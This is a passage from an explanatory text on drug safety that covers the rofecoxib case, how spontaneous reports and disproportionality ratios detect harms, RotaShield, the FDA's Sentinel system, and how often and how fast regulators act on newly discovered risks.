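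Five years later, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the journal's editors, reported that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Leaving them out reduced the count in that group from 20 to 17, against 4 in the comparison group, and the relative risk from 5.00 to 4.25. Either set of figures would have alarmed a reader.

The omission did more to distort the article's account of who was at risk. Bombardier and colleagues had reported that the 4% of patients whose history of heart disease or stroke called for aspirin had 38% of the heart attacks. Among the other patients, they wrote, the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant. All three missing heart attacks occurred in that larger group. Including them raised the count on rofecoxib from 9 to 12, against 4 on the other drug, and the relative risk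 from 2.25 to 3.00. The difference still fell just short of significance, but it was less reassuring to a doctor who planned to give rofecoxib only to patients with healthy hearts.

According to Curfman and colleagues, an internal memorandum shows that at least two of the authors knew about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The authors replied that the cases came after a preset cutoff date and that the FDA had received the full data. The editors answered that the authors never mentioned this cutoff in the article and kept counting stomach events after it. The editors were also open to criticism, because they had known about the extra heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA made the data public.

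### Adding up the trials

Soon after the withdrawal, Jüni and colleagues examined whether combining the trials could have revealed the danger earlier. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), they pooled randomised trials in patients with arthritis and similar conditions, adding each one as its results became available. By the end of 2000, the pooled trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.30, with an interval from 1.22 to 4.33. The relative risk did not differ clearly between trials that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. From separate observational studies, they estimated that naproxen reduces the risk of a heart attack by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR result.

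But at least 40% of those 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR, so this was not independent confirmation. With so few cases, Jüni and colleagues could have missed a real difference between comparators. They also left out the Alzheimer's trials, Merck's best evidence, because they included only trials in chronic muscle and joint disorders.

In 2009, other researchers avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. They pooled patient-level data on 20,152 people from all 30 such trials that Merck had conducted before the withdrawal, and counted clot-related events together with deaths from any cause. The table shows what they would have found if they had done this analysis at each of four dates. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if rofecoxib had no effect.

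| Data available by | Rate on rofecoxib ÷ rate on placebo | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | .07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | .05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | .02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | below .001 |

As data accumulated, the estimated increase shrank from 118% to about 40%, but the evidence for some increase became much stronger. By the time the label changed, a pooled analysis of this kind would have passed the usual test of significance.

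Merck was also pooling its trials during these years, and it saw no difference between rofecoxib and placebo. This is probably partly because it counted different outcomes from the 2009 analysis. Merck's main measure was heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes. In the Alzheimer's trials, 36 patients died on rofecoxib and 19 on placebo, but Merck saw no pattern in the causes of death that pointed to the drug. The 2009 analysis included all of these deaths. This avoids arguments about what killed each patient, but the researchers chose the measure after they knew the drug was harmful.

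### The trial that ended it

Merck began enrolling patients in the APPROVe trial in February 2000 to find out whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps from coming back. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 1,287 people took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 took placebo. Forty-six people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clots. The relative risk, allowing for time in the trial, was 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The safety board recommended stopping the trial. Merck told the FDA in the last week of September 2004 and withdrew the drug on September 30, when about two million people were taking it.

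Bresalier and colleagues also wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. This implied that people who had taken rofecoxib for a few months were safe, and it gave Merck an innocent explanation for why its shorter trials had appeared to show no extra risk. But it was hard to reconcile with VIGOR, where the two groups' risks had begun to diverge after about one month.

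The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included follow-up after patients stopped the drug, and did not support the claim. By then 59 people in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group had had a heart attack or stroke, or had died from vascular or unknown causes. The ratio between the groups did not change substantially over time, and the data were compatible with an increase in risk that began early.

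### How many people were harmed?

Graham told the senators that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Others have rounded the upper figure to 140,000. This is an extrapolation from trials, and nobody counted the cases. The basic calculation is:

extra cases = years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

Suppose patients take the drug for a million patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking it for one year), and one in 100 would have a heart attack each year even without it. That makes 10,000 expected heart attacks. A relative risk of 1.5 would add 5,000, one of 2 would add 10,000, and one of 5 would add 40,000.

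Graham took the relative risks from VIGOR and APPROVe. The VIGOR figure comes from a high dose, and it is inflated if naproxen protects against heart attacks. Graham had also studied patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. Their risk was 1.5 times as high on ordinary doses of rofecoxib as on a similar drug, celecoxib (Celebrex), and 3.7 times as high on high doses. Those figures gave an estimate of nearly 28,000 extra cases, which Graham called extremely conservative. It would be too low if celecoxib also raises the risk. The background rate is uncertain too. In one study of ordinary patients, naproxen users had about eight times as many heart attacks per year as the naproxen group in VIGOR. The true number of extra cases may well be in the tens of thousands, but the data do not support a more exact figure.

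### What Merck and the FDA could have known

The evidence before 2004 conflicted. The completed Alzheimer's trials gave a relative risk of 1.01 for clot-related events, which is almost no increase. Some observational studies found more heart attacks on rofecoxib and others did not. Merck gave the FDA its prostacyclin findings in 1998, set up independent panels to check suspected heart attacks, and ran the trial that exposed the risk. In 2005, Villalba denied that the FDA had been inattentive, according to the Sun Journal.

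In hindsight, we also know which of many possible harms were real. Regulators watch thousands of drugs, and if they retest the pooled data after every new trial, some harmless drugs will show a statistically significant risk by chance. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier. The evidence from 2000 and 2001 more clearly supports a prominent warning and an urgent placebo-controlled trial. Whether it also justified withdrawal depends on how much weight we give to the stomach bleeding that the drug prevented.

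Even allowing for hindsight, some of Merck's decisions are hard to excuse. In the final Alzheimer's data from 2003, patients on rofecoxib had fewer clot-related events than those on placebo for the first 18 months and more afterwards. Merck noticed this, looked for the same pattern in its pooled trials, did not find it, and attributed the change to chance. That conclusion may have been statistically sound, but Merck had now explained away two warnings in the drug's favour, for a different reason each time.

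### Would a larger trial have been enough?

Low statistical power explains why the FDA could not judge rofecoxib's heart risk in 1999, but it explains much less of the delay after VIGOR. APPROVe had a third as many patients as VIGOR but followed them for longer, so total exposure was similar, at about 6,400 patient-years in APPROVe and 5,400 in VIGOR. APPROVe settled the question mainly because it compared rofecoxib with a placebo, whereas VIGOR compared it with naproxen. If Merck had enrolled 80,000 patients in VIGOR, it would have measured the relative heart risk of the two drugs more precisely, but it still could not have told how much of the difference came from rofecoxib causing harm and how much from naproxen protecting the heart.

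A trial can also miss a harm completely if the comparison drug carries a similar risk. Merck was reassured that rates of heart attack and stroke were similar on rofecoxib, ibuprofen and diclofenac. In 2005, after a wider review, the FDA concluded that many of the older painkillers seemed to carry a comparable risk, so rofecoxib could be dangerous even if it looked safe next to them.

Merck and the FDA also gave the drug the benefit of the doubt. VIGOR had produced a *signal*, which is evidence that a drug may cause a harm, strong enough to investigate but not yet proof. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. Requiring that much certainty protects patients when a company has to prove that its drug works, but when the question is harm, it leaves them exposed while the evidence accumulates. Patients would have lost little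 if the FDA had been more cautious, since nearly 30 other painkillers were on sale.

Finally, Merck both sold rofecoxib and held most of the data. In 1998 a Merck scientist compared heart problems in the rofecoxib trials with those of untreated patients in the company's other studies, and found more than double the risk in women. Comparisons across different trials are unreliable, but this one was a reason to look further, and Singh told the senators that, as far as he knew, Merck never made it public. Secrecy helps explain why outside researchers could not pool all the placebo-controlled trials until years after the drug left the market. It does not explain the FDA's hesitation, because the agency had the full VIGOR count by February 2001.

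## How are a drug's harms found after it goes on sale?

Merck learned how dangerous rofecoxib was from large trials it was running for other reasons. Most drugs never have another trial of that size after approval, so regulators must learn about their harms from patients outside trials. *Pharmacovigilance* is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, especially after they go on sale. It relies mainly on reports from people who suspect that a drug has hurt someone, and on the records that hospitals and insurers keep on everyone they treat or cover.

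### Who reports, and where the reports go

A *spontaneous report* is an account of a suspected adverse reaction that a doctor, patient or company sends in outside a study. It needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction. Many reports also give the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines and a short narrative. Doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily, but companies must pass on the reports they receive, generally within 15 days if the reaction is serious. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction, and the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), tells the public that they don't need to be certain about the cause.

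American reports go to the FDA. In *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*, Lakhan (2026) counted 32.8 million of them on March 11, 2026, the day the FDA opened a public website that shows reports in real time instead of quarterly. Nearly 2.1 million were from 2025, a number that will grow as the agency processes late reports. Consumers had sent 48% of the reports, and another 49% came from a category that combines health professionals and drug companies. The patient's age was missing from 38.5% of reports, which makes it hard for a reviewer to judge whether a heart attack, for example, is surprising.

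The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the European Union's database, EudraVigilance. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received 1,765,581 reports on marketed drugs in 2025, almost two-thirds of them about patients outside Europe. Many of those patients also appear in the FDA's database, so the two totals can't be added together. One case may also lead to several reports as new details arrive, so the 31.2 million reports in EudraVigilance describe only 17.9 million cases.

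Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme after the thalidomide disaster. The scheme has collected more than 1.3 million reports, and members of the public now send in more of them than any other group. The MHRA assessed over 101,000 reports of adverse drug reactions in 2024–25.

Very few of these reports lead to an investigation. In 2025 EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, some of which came from national regulators. Drug companies have contributed little to this work. In a pilot scheme that began in 2018, some companies searched EudraVigilance and notified regulators of anything new. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 notifications, and regulators had confirmed one as a signal. The EU has now ended the scheme.

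### Finding a pattern in two million reports

No one can read two million reports a year and remember which reactions recur with which drugs, so regulators first screen the reports with software. It searches for reactions that make up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug, a method called *disproportionality analysis*.

Suppose a regulator has 400 reports on a new drug, and 20 of them name liver failure. It also has 100,000 reports on all other drugs, and 1,000 of those name liver failure. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares:

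PRR = (20 / 400) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 5% / 1% = 5

If liver failure made up the usual share of reports on the new drug, the regulator would expect four cases instead of 20.

Evans, Waller and Davis developed the method on Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). For a signal, they required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and 4 is roughly the cutoff for the usual 5% significance level. The liver failure example has a chi-squared value of about 60.

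They then tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs that had many reports. It flagged 481 combinations of a drug and a reaction. About 70% were known adverse reactions, and 13% were probably caused by the illness the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, roughly 80 combinations, needed further evaluation.

Reviewers have to read the reports behind each new combination of drug and reaction to check whether the reaction began after the patient started the drug, whether it stopped when the patient stopped, and whether another medicine or illness explains it better. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as essential. Outside researchers often can't do it, because the FDA withholds the reports' narratives from its public files to protect patients' privacy.

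### Why a ratio of five is not a fivefold risk

The regulator in the example has a signal but doesn't know how likely the drug is to cause liver failure. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that spontaneous reports contain no information about people who took the drug and stayed well. With the same ratio of 5, 20 cases could mean 1 in 500 users if 10,000 people have taken the drug, or 1 in 500,000 if ten million have.

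It can also change while the drug's effect on the liver stays exactly the same:

| What happens | Liver failure reports on the new drug | Liver failure reports on all other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 of 400 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 5 |
| News coverage prompts doctors to report 20 more cases that they had noticed but ignored | 40 of 420 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 9.5 |
| 1,600 patients report that the new drug makes them feel sick | 20 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1 |
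| A lawsuit over another drug brings in 4,000 reports of liver failure | 20 of 400 | 5,000 of 104,000 | 1.04 |

A ratio near 1 therefore does little to rule out a harm. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the drug is safe, because a large number of other reports can hide a real problem.

Publicity distorts real data too. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn for causing severe muscle breakdown, doctors reported more cases of the same harm with related drugs. Lakhan found more than 356,000 reports on the heartburn medicine Zantac, making it one of the most reported products in the FDA's database. Companies took it off the US market by 2020 over a possible carcinogen, and tens of thousands of people sued. The lawsuits probably account for many of the reports.

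Some researchers have checked whether these ratios at least track the risks measured in proper studies. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to weak, even for the well-understood reactions where the comparison works best. They also advise against ranking drugs by safety using the ratios, a common practice in published papers.

### Most reactions go unreported

Researchers can measure how many adverse reactions go unreported by looking for every reaction in a hospital or a group of medical practices, then checking how many were reported to the authorities. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

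The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more often than minor ones. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious reactions. In 19 studies, each of a specific serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for missing ones, because studies disagree too much about the share of cases that go unreported. The middle half of their estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If 18% of cases reach the regulator, 20 reports mean about 110 cases, and if 2% do, they mean 1,000. The 14 cases of liver failure on the antibiotic trovafloxacin reported to the FDA could likewise represent a few dozen patients or several hundred.

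Under-reporting distorts the proportional reporting ratio less. If doctors fail to report 94% of all reactions, every count shrinks by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. But the regulator has to wait longer for a signal. With 6% of cases reported, about 50 patients must suffer the reaction before the regulator can expect the three reports that Evans and colleagues required.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries on why doctors, nurses and pharmacists don't report adverse reactions. It sorted the reasons using a list of "deadly sins" that William Inman, a British drug safety physician, proposed in 1976. Ignorance, such as not knowing how to report or believing that only serious reactions count, appeared in 86% of the studies. Lethargy,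 such as having no time or putting it off, appeared in 85%. In 45%, some professionals feared looking foolish if they reported only a suspicion.

These percentages are shares of studies, not of people. In the studies that asked about ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. The figures also depend on professionals knowing and admitting their reasons. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009.

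In 46% of the studies, some professionals believed that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market, or that any serious reactions are already known by then. They took a trial that found no harm as proof that the drug is harmless. A doctor who believes this is less likely to suspect the drug when a patient falls ill, and so less likely to send a report that would show the belief is wrong.

### RotaShield

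Reports can still reveal a harm quickly, as they did with the vaccine RotaShield. The FDA licensed it in August 1998 against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label mentioned the condition and the authorities knew to watch for it.

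By July 7, 1999, the US vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could do something that is rarely possible with a drug, because it knew roughly how many doses doctors had given and how often the condition normally occurs. About 1.5 million doses had gone to infants by June 1, and in one state's records about 51 in 100,000 infants a year were admitted to hospital with the condition. The number of cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose was therefore

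1,500,000 × (7 / 365) × (51 / 100,000) ≈ 15

Of the infants vaccinated by June 1, 11 were reported to have fallen ill within a week of a dose, fewer than the 15 expected by chance. But the CDC normally hears about only a fraction of cases, so 11 reports was suspiciously many. Almost all the infants had also fallen ill after the first of the three doses, whereas chance cases would have been spread more evenly. Early figures from Minnesota and a Californian health plan also suggested a link to the vaccine, though they were based on a handful of cases.

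On July 16 the CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine until it knew more. The publicity prompted more reports, as it usually does, and by the end of the year the reporting system held nearly 100 confirmed cases.

Investigators needed a study with a comparison group to find out whether the vaccine, RotaShield, was to blame. The CDC and health departments in 19 states compared the vaccination records of 429 infants who had had intussusception with those of 1,763 similar infants who had not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high three to 14 days after the first dose as they were without the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield because of the preliminary results in October 1999, about 14 months after it was licensed.

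The final estimate was one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated. At that rate, the 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials should have included one or two extra cases, too few to recognise. That is why Merck's later trial of RotaTeq had to be so large.

### Why reports miss common harms

Intussusception was likely to be discovered through reports because it sends a healthy baby to hospital within days of a vaccination that the parents remember. Cutroneo and colleagues give two similar examples from drugs: Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels away, and torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Both are so rare and so often caused by a medicine that a doctor who sees a case will ask what the patient has been taking.

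Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, and a million people take it. About 100 people will get liver failure from the drug, and almost none of them would have had it otherwise. Even if doctors report only 6% of these cases, the regulator will get six reports, twice the minimum of three.

Another drug might raise the risk of a heart attack by half in patients who already have a 1% chance of one each year. Among a million users, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, fifty times the number of people harmed by the first drug. But a doctor with 200 patients on the drug would see about three heart attacks a year instead of two, and could attribute any of them to age or smoking. The doctor would have no particular reason to suspect the drug or file a report. Even if a few reports did arrive, they would barely change the ratio, because heart attacks already make up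 a sizeable share of the reports on other drugs. Rofecoxib caused this kind of harm, and it took randomised trials to establish that.

### Searching health records

Insurers and hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone blames a drug. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could use such records, and after a pilot the agency launched the full version, Sentinel, in 2016. Researchers call this *active surveillance*, because the regulator searches for cases instead of waiting for people to report them.

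Each insurer or health system keeps its own records in a shared format rather than sending them to the FDA. The FDA sends them all the same program, which they run on their own computers, and then combines the results they return. Because the records include patients who took the drug and stayed well, analysts can calculate actual rates of harm.

Insurance records can also include enough patients to detect a small increase in risk. By the formula used earlier for rosiglitazone, a study needs about 7,700 people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in heart attacks from 1% to 1.5%. Few drugs have that many long-term patients in their trials, but a popular drug can have that many users in insurance records within months.

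The hard part is choosing the comparison group. Doctors don't prescribe at random, so people who take a drug differ from people who don't. Comparing users of a diabetes drug with the general public would show more heart attacks among the users even if the drug were harmless, because diabetes damages the heart. Analysts therefore usually compare people who have just started the drug with people who have just started another treatment for the same illness, and adjust for age, other diseases and other medicines.

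After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran (Pradaxa) in 2010, it received many more reports of serious bleeding on dabigatran than on the older drug warfarin. But doctors had known for half a century that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report it again. When the agency used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of each drug, it found that bleeding was roughly twice as common on warfarin.

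That analysis didn't fully adjust for differences between the patients. In 2014 the FDA published a study of about 134,000 older patients that matched people taking dabigatran with people taking warfarin. Those on dabigatran had about two-thirds fewer brain haemorrhages but 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel. This better comparison showed that the reports had exaggerated the danger and that the first analysis had missed part of it.

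Even careful matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Insurance records rarely show whether a patient smokes or buys aspirin over the counter. Such differences are very unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase in risk, like the one found with RotaShield, but they could account for all of a 20% increase, and adding more patients to the study wouldn't rule that out.

### Checking again as the data arrive

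Regulators would like to check a new drug every month instead of waiting years for one large analysis, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. If analysts test a harmless drug at the 5% level after each of 10 equal batches of data, and raise an alarm at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. With 20 checks, it is about 25%.

*Sequential* methods solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole series at 5%. A real harm therefore takes somewhat longer to reach the threshold than it would in a single test planned for the right moment.

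From 2006, the CDC and several health plans used a sequential method to monitor a new vaccine that combined protection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, checking the data every week. By early 2008 they had found that one-year-olds who received it had about twice as many fever-related seizures in the second week after vaccination as those who received the usual two injections on the same day, or one extra seizure for every 2,300 children. Seizures with fever are common at that age, so few paediatricians would have blamed the choice of vaccine.

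Health records are also incomplete. They show that a patient collected a prescription, but not whether they took it. Insurers record the diagnoses they pay for, so their records may omit the sexual side effects of an antidepressant. Many Americans change insurers every few years, which makes it hard to follow them long enough to see a slow-growing cancer. Analysts also usually have to choose a harm before they can search for it. The FDA has begun to scan Sentinel's data for unexpected harms too, but a scan can only find those that have a diagnosis code. For other harms, regulators still depend on a doctor or patient to notice and report them.

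## How often do approved drugs prove harmful, and how fast do regulators act?

Rofecoxib and RotaShield both left the market, but most drugs with a newly discovered harm stay on it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one of three events: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new *boxed warning* (the FDA's most prominent safety warning on a drug's label) or a safety communication, which alerts doctors and patients to a newly recognised risk. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

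Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals. According to Patient Care, a medical news site, the painkiller valdecoxib (2005) and the bowel drug tegaserod (2007) were withdrawn because of heart risks, and the psoriasis drug efalizumab (2009) because of a rare brain infection.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) extended the period to 2019 in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* and found that 23.2% of the resulting 560 drugs had a later safety action. The drop from 32% may be partly because the newest drugs have been on sale for less time. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, 1.4% of the drugs left the market for safety reasons and 14.5% received a new boxed warning.

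A newly approved drug has roughly a 1 in 70 chance of being withdrawn for safety reasons over the following decade or so, and a 1 in 7 chance of getting a new boxed warning. Trials often miss serious risks, but seldom ones that require withdrawing the drug.

These figures count decisions by regulators and companies, not harm to patients. A widely used drug that stays on sale with a new warning may have injured far more people than a rarely used one that was withdrawn. The figures also leave out harms that nobody has recognised, and doctors don't report most adverse reactions. Some new warnings, however, concern harms that the trials had already detected but underestimated.

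The rate also depends heavily on which events researchers count. Downing and colleagues left out ordinary label changes (Modest 2017, *Primary Care Corner with Geoffrey Modest MD*). *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* included them and found a later safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%). Without those changes, at most 12 of the 52 (23%) would have counted, close to the 21.4% that Downing and colleagues found for cancer and blood drugs at ten years.

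### Which drugs had more problems

Downing and colleagues checked whether features known at approval predicted later events. Psychiatric drugs had the highest rate, with a rate ratio of 3.78 after adjustment for other features, and 60% of them had an event within ten years. The FDA sometimes puts one warning on a whole class of drugs, as it did with antidepressants in 2004, which may explain part of the difference. The rate was also higher for biologics, medicines made from living cells or organisms (1.93), and for drugs the FDA approved close to its legal deadline (1.90).

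Rushed decisions may explain the deadline result. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had only 0.46 times as many safety events as other drugs, so a fast review alone doesn't predict safety problems. Reviewers may finish quickly when the evidence is clear and take until close to the deadline when it isn't.

Drugs with *accelerated approval* had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events of other drugs. The FDA uses this route for serious illnesses with few good treatments. It approves the drug based on an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Patients get the drug years sooner, but doctors know less about it when they start prescribing it. The extra trial may also reveal harms that nobody would have looked for in another drug, which would raise the number of events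 even if the drugs were no more dangerous.

Regulators sometimes withdraw approval because later evidence fails to confirm a drug's benefit. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes bevacizumab (Avastin), which received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because of a modest effect on tumour growth. The later trial did not show that women lived longer, and the FDA revoked the approval for that use in 2011. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011, and the FDA did not revoke its approval until 2023. The drugs' side effects had not necessarily worsened, but there was no longer a proven benefit to justify them.

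Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach a first safety action. This fits the rule of three. If only 500 people take a drug each year, a harm that affects 1 in 2,000 of them will appear on average once every four years.

### From the first report to withdrawal

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified 462 medicines that regulators or companies had withdrawn in at least one country, almost all between 1953 and 2013. They then searched for the first published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The median gap between that report and the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but a quarter of those took eight years or more.

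First reports came sooner for newer drugs, probably because reporting systems had improved, but earlier reports did not lead to faster action. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators had trouble deciding whether the drug was to blame, and that countries differed in how they responded. Of the 462 medicines, 179 left the market in only one country. Some may never have been sold elsewhere, but the researchers could not check this.

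For 330 of the medicines (71%), the best evidence available before withdrawal was classed as case reports. Randomised trials or systematic reviews, like those that revealed rofecoxib's harms, were available for only 33. The grading scheme puts case-control studies, such as the one on RotaShield, at the same level as case reports, so some of the 330 decisions may have had stronger evidence behind them. The share of withdrawn drugs for which case reports were the best evidence fell from 85% for those launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s. It was 35% for launches from 2000 to 2008, but that is only 9 of 26 drugs.

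A sample made up only of withdrawn drugs can't show whether case reports are good evidence, even though they preceded so many of the withdrawals. That also depends on how many other drugs drew equally alarming reports but turned out to be harmless. Case reports would be a poor guide if there were 3,000 such drugs and an excellent one if there were only 30, but the 462 withdrawals would look the same in both cases.

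The sample also can't show how often approved drugs are withdrawn, because it leaves out the drugs that stayed on sale. Onakpoya and colleagues cite other figures for this, including one that under 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were withdrawn.

The delays make regulators look faster with recent drugs than they may really be, because the sample includes only drugs withdrawn by 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could have a delay of at most eight years, while one launched in 1965 could have taken forty. Not all of the six years was wasted, since the first report may have described a single patient, and no regulator could reasonably have banned a drug on that basis.

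### What regulators can do short of withdrawal

Withdrawing a drug also takes it away from the patients it helps, so regulators usually choose a milder measure. They can add a warning to the label, remove an approved use, restrict who may prescribe and receive the drug, or require the company to study the risk.

When the FDA was dealing with rofecoxib, it could not order a label change, and it could demand studies after approval only in special cases, such as for drugs that had received accelerated approval or that children might use. In March 2006 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA also had no criteria for deciding which safety action to take and when.

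In September 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, usually shortened to FDAAA. Besides ordering the surveillance system that became Sentinel, it let the FDA require a study to assess a known serious risk, to follow up a signal of one, or to look for a serious risk that nobody expected. That power took effect on March 25, 2008, according to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments Legislative Background*. The agency could also now set a timetable for negotiations over a label and order the change if they failed. (Lawmakers have since proposed some similar powers over AI models.)

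The law also created *risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, which are safety programmes for individual drugs. *Use of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020) reports that the mildest programmes initially required pharmacies to give patients a printed guide. The strictest required doctors to complete training, pharmacies to be certified, or patients to join a registry.

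The FDA used several of its powers together on Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys muscle. Two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. The manufacturer, Sarepta, stopped supplying it for such patients, and in November the FDA (2025) removed these patients from the approved use. The FDA kept the therapy available for patients aged four and over who can still walk, but added a boxed warning and told Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year. If none of them develops liver failure, the upper limit on its rate will be 1.5% by the rule of three.

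It is unclear whether the 2007 law made the FDA faster. Doernberg and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after it took effect. Within five years of approval, the agency had taken a safety action on 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones. Chance could explain that difference (P = .06), and a lower rate could mean either safer drugs or more missed harms. Among the drugs with an action in those five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This is encouraging, but it covers only 91 drugs, and other things changed over the same period. Across all the drugs, there was no statistically significant difference in the time to a first action.

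The European Union asks for more planning in advance. A company that wants to sell a new drug there must submit a *risk management plan*, which lists the drug's important known and suspected risks and any missing information, such as its effects in pregnancy. The company must say how it will investigate each item and limit the harm, and it must update the plan as evidence arrives.

Japan uses the same three categories, and *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns in Japanese Risk Management Plans* tracked 38 of its plans for eight years after approval. The plans initially listed 119 suspected risks. Companies later moved 14 of these to the list of known risks, removed none as unfounded, and still listed the other 105 as suspected at the end. The plans also gained 29 known risks that had not been on the original list of suspected risks, so they had not anticipated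 about two-thirds of the newly confirmed risks. Most additions were to drugs that had since gained further approvals, which suggests that new uses bring new risks.

### Natalizumab's return

The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri) for multiple sclerosis in November 2004, after seeing one year of results from two trials. In February 2005 its maker, Biogen Idec, withdrew it. Three trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by a common virus that a healthy immune system keeps in check. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* reports that two of them died. PML is so rare that three cases among trial patients were enough to implicate the drug.

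But natalizumab worked, and some patients had no other options left. Biogen Idec reviewed trial patients who had taken it to look for further cases, and in March 2006 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the drug should return. Psychiatric Times reported that FDA staff had written that the risk was "not well quantified" and that they could not tell which patients should accept it. All 12 advisers voted to bring the drug back, though five opposed its use as a first treatment.

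Natalizumab returned to the market in June 2006 under a restricted distribution programme. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that the drug was for patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them. They also had to take it on its own, because nobody knew how other drugs that act on the immune system might change the risk. According to FDAnews (2006), the agency acknowledged that there would be more deaths and called the decision to let a withdrawn drug return "rare".

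More cases did follow. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* puts the rate at about 4 in 1,000 patients. Of those who develop the disease, 70 to 75% survive, so roughly one in every 1,000 people treated dies from it. Doctors have learned to recognise which patients are most at risk, partly by testing their blood for antibodies to the virus. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the restricted programme for not requiring doctors to report the test result, which means a high-risk patient can go unnoticed.

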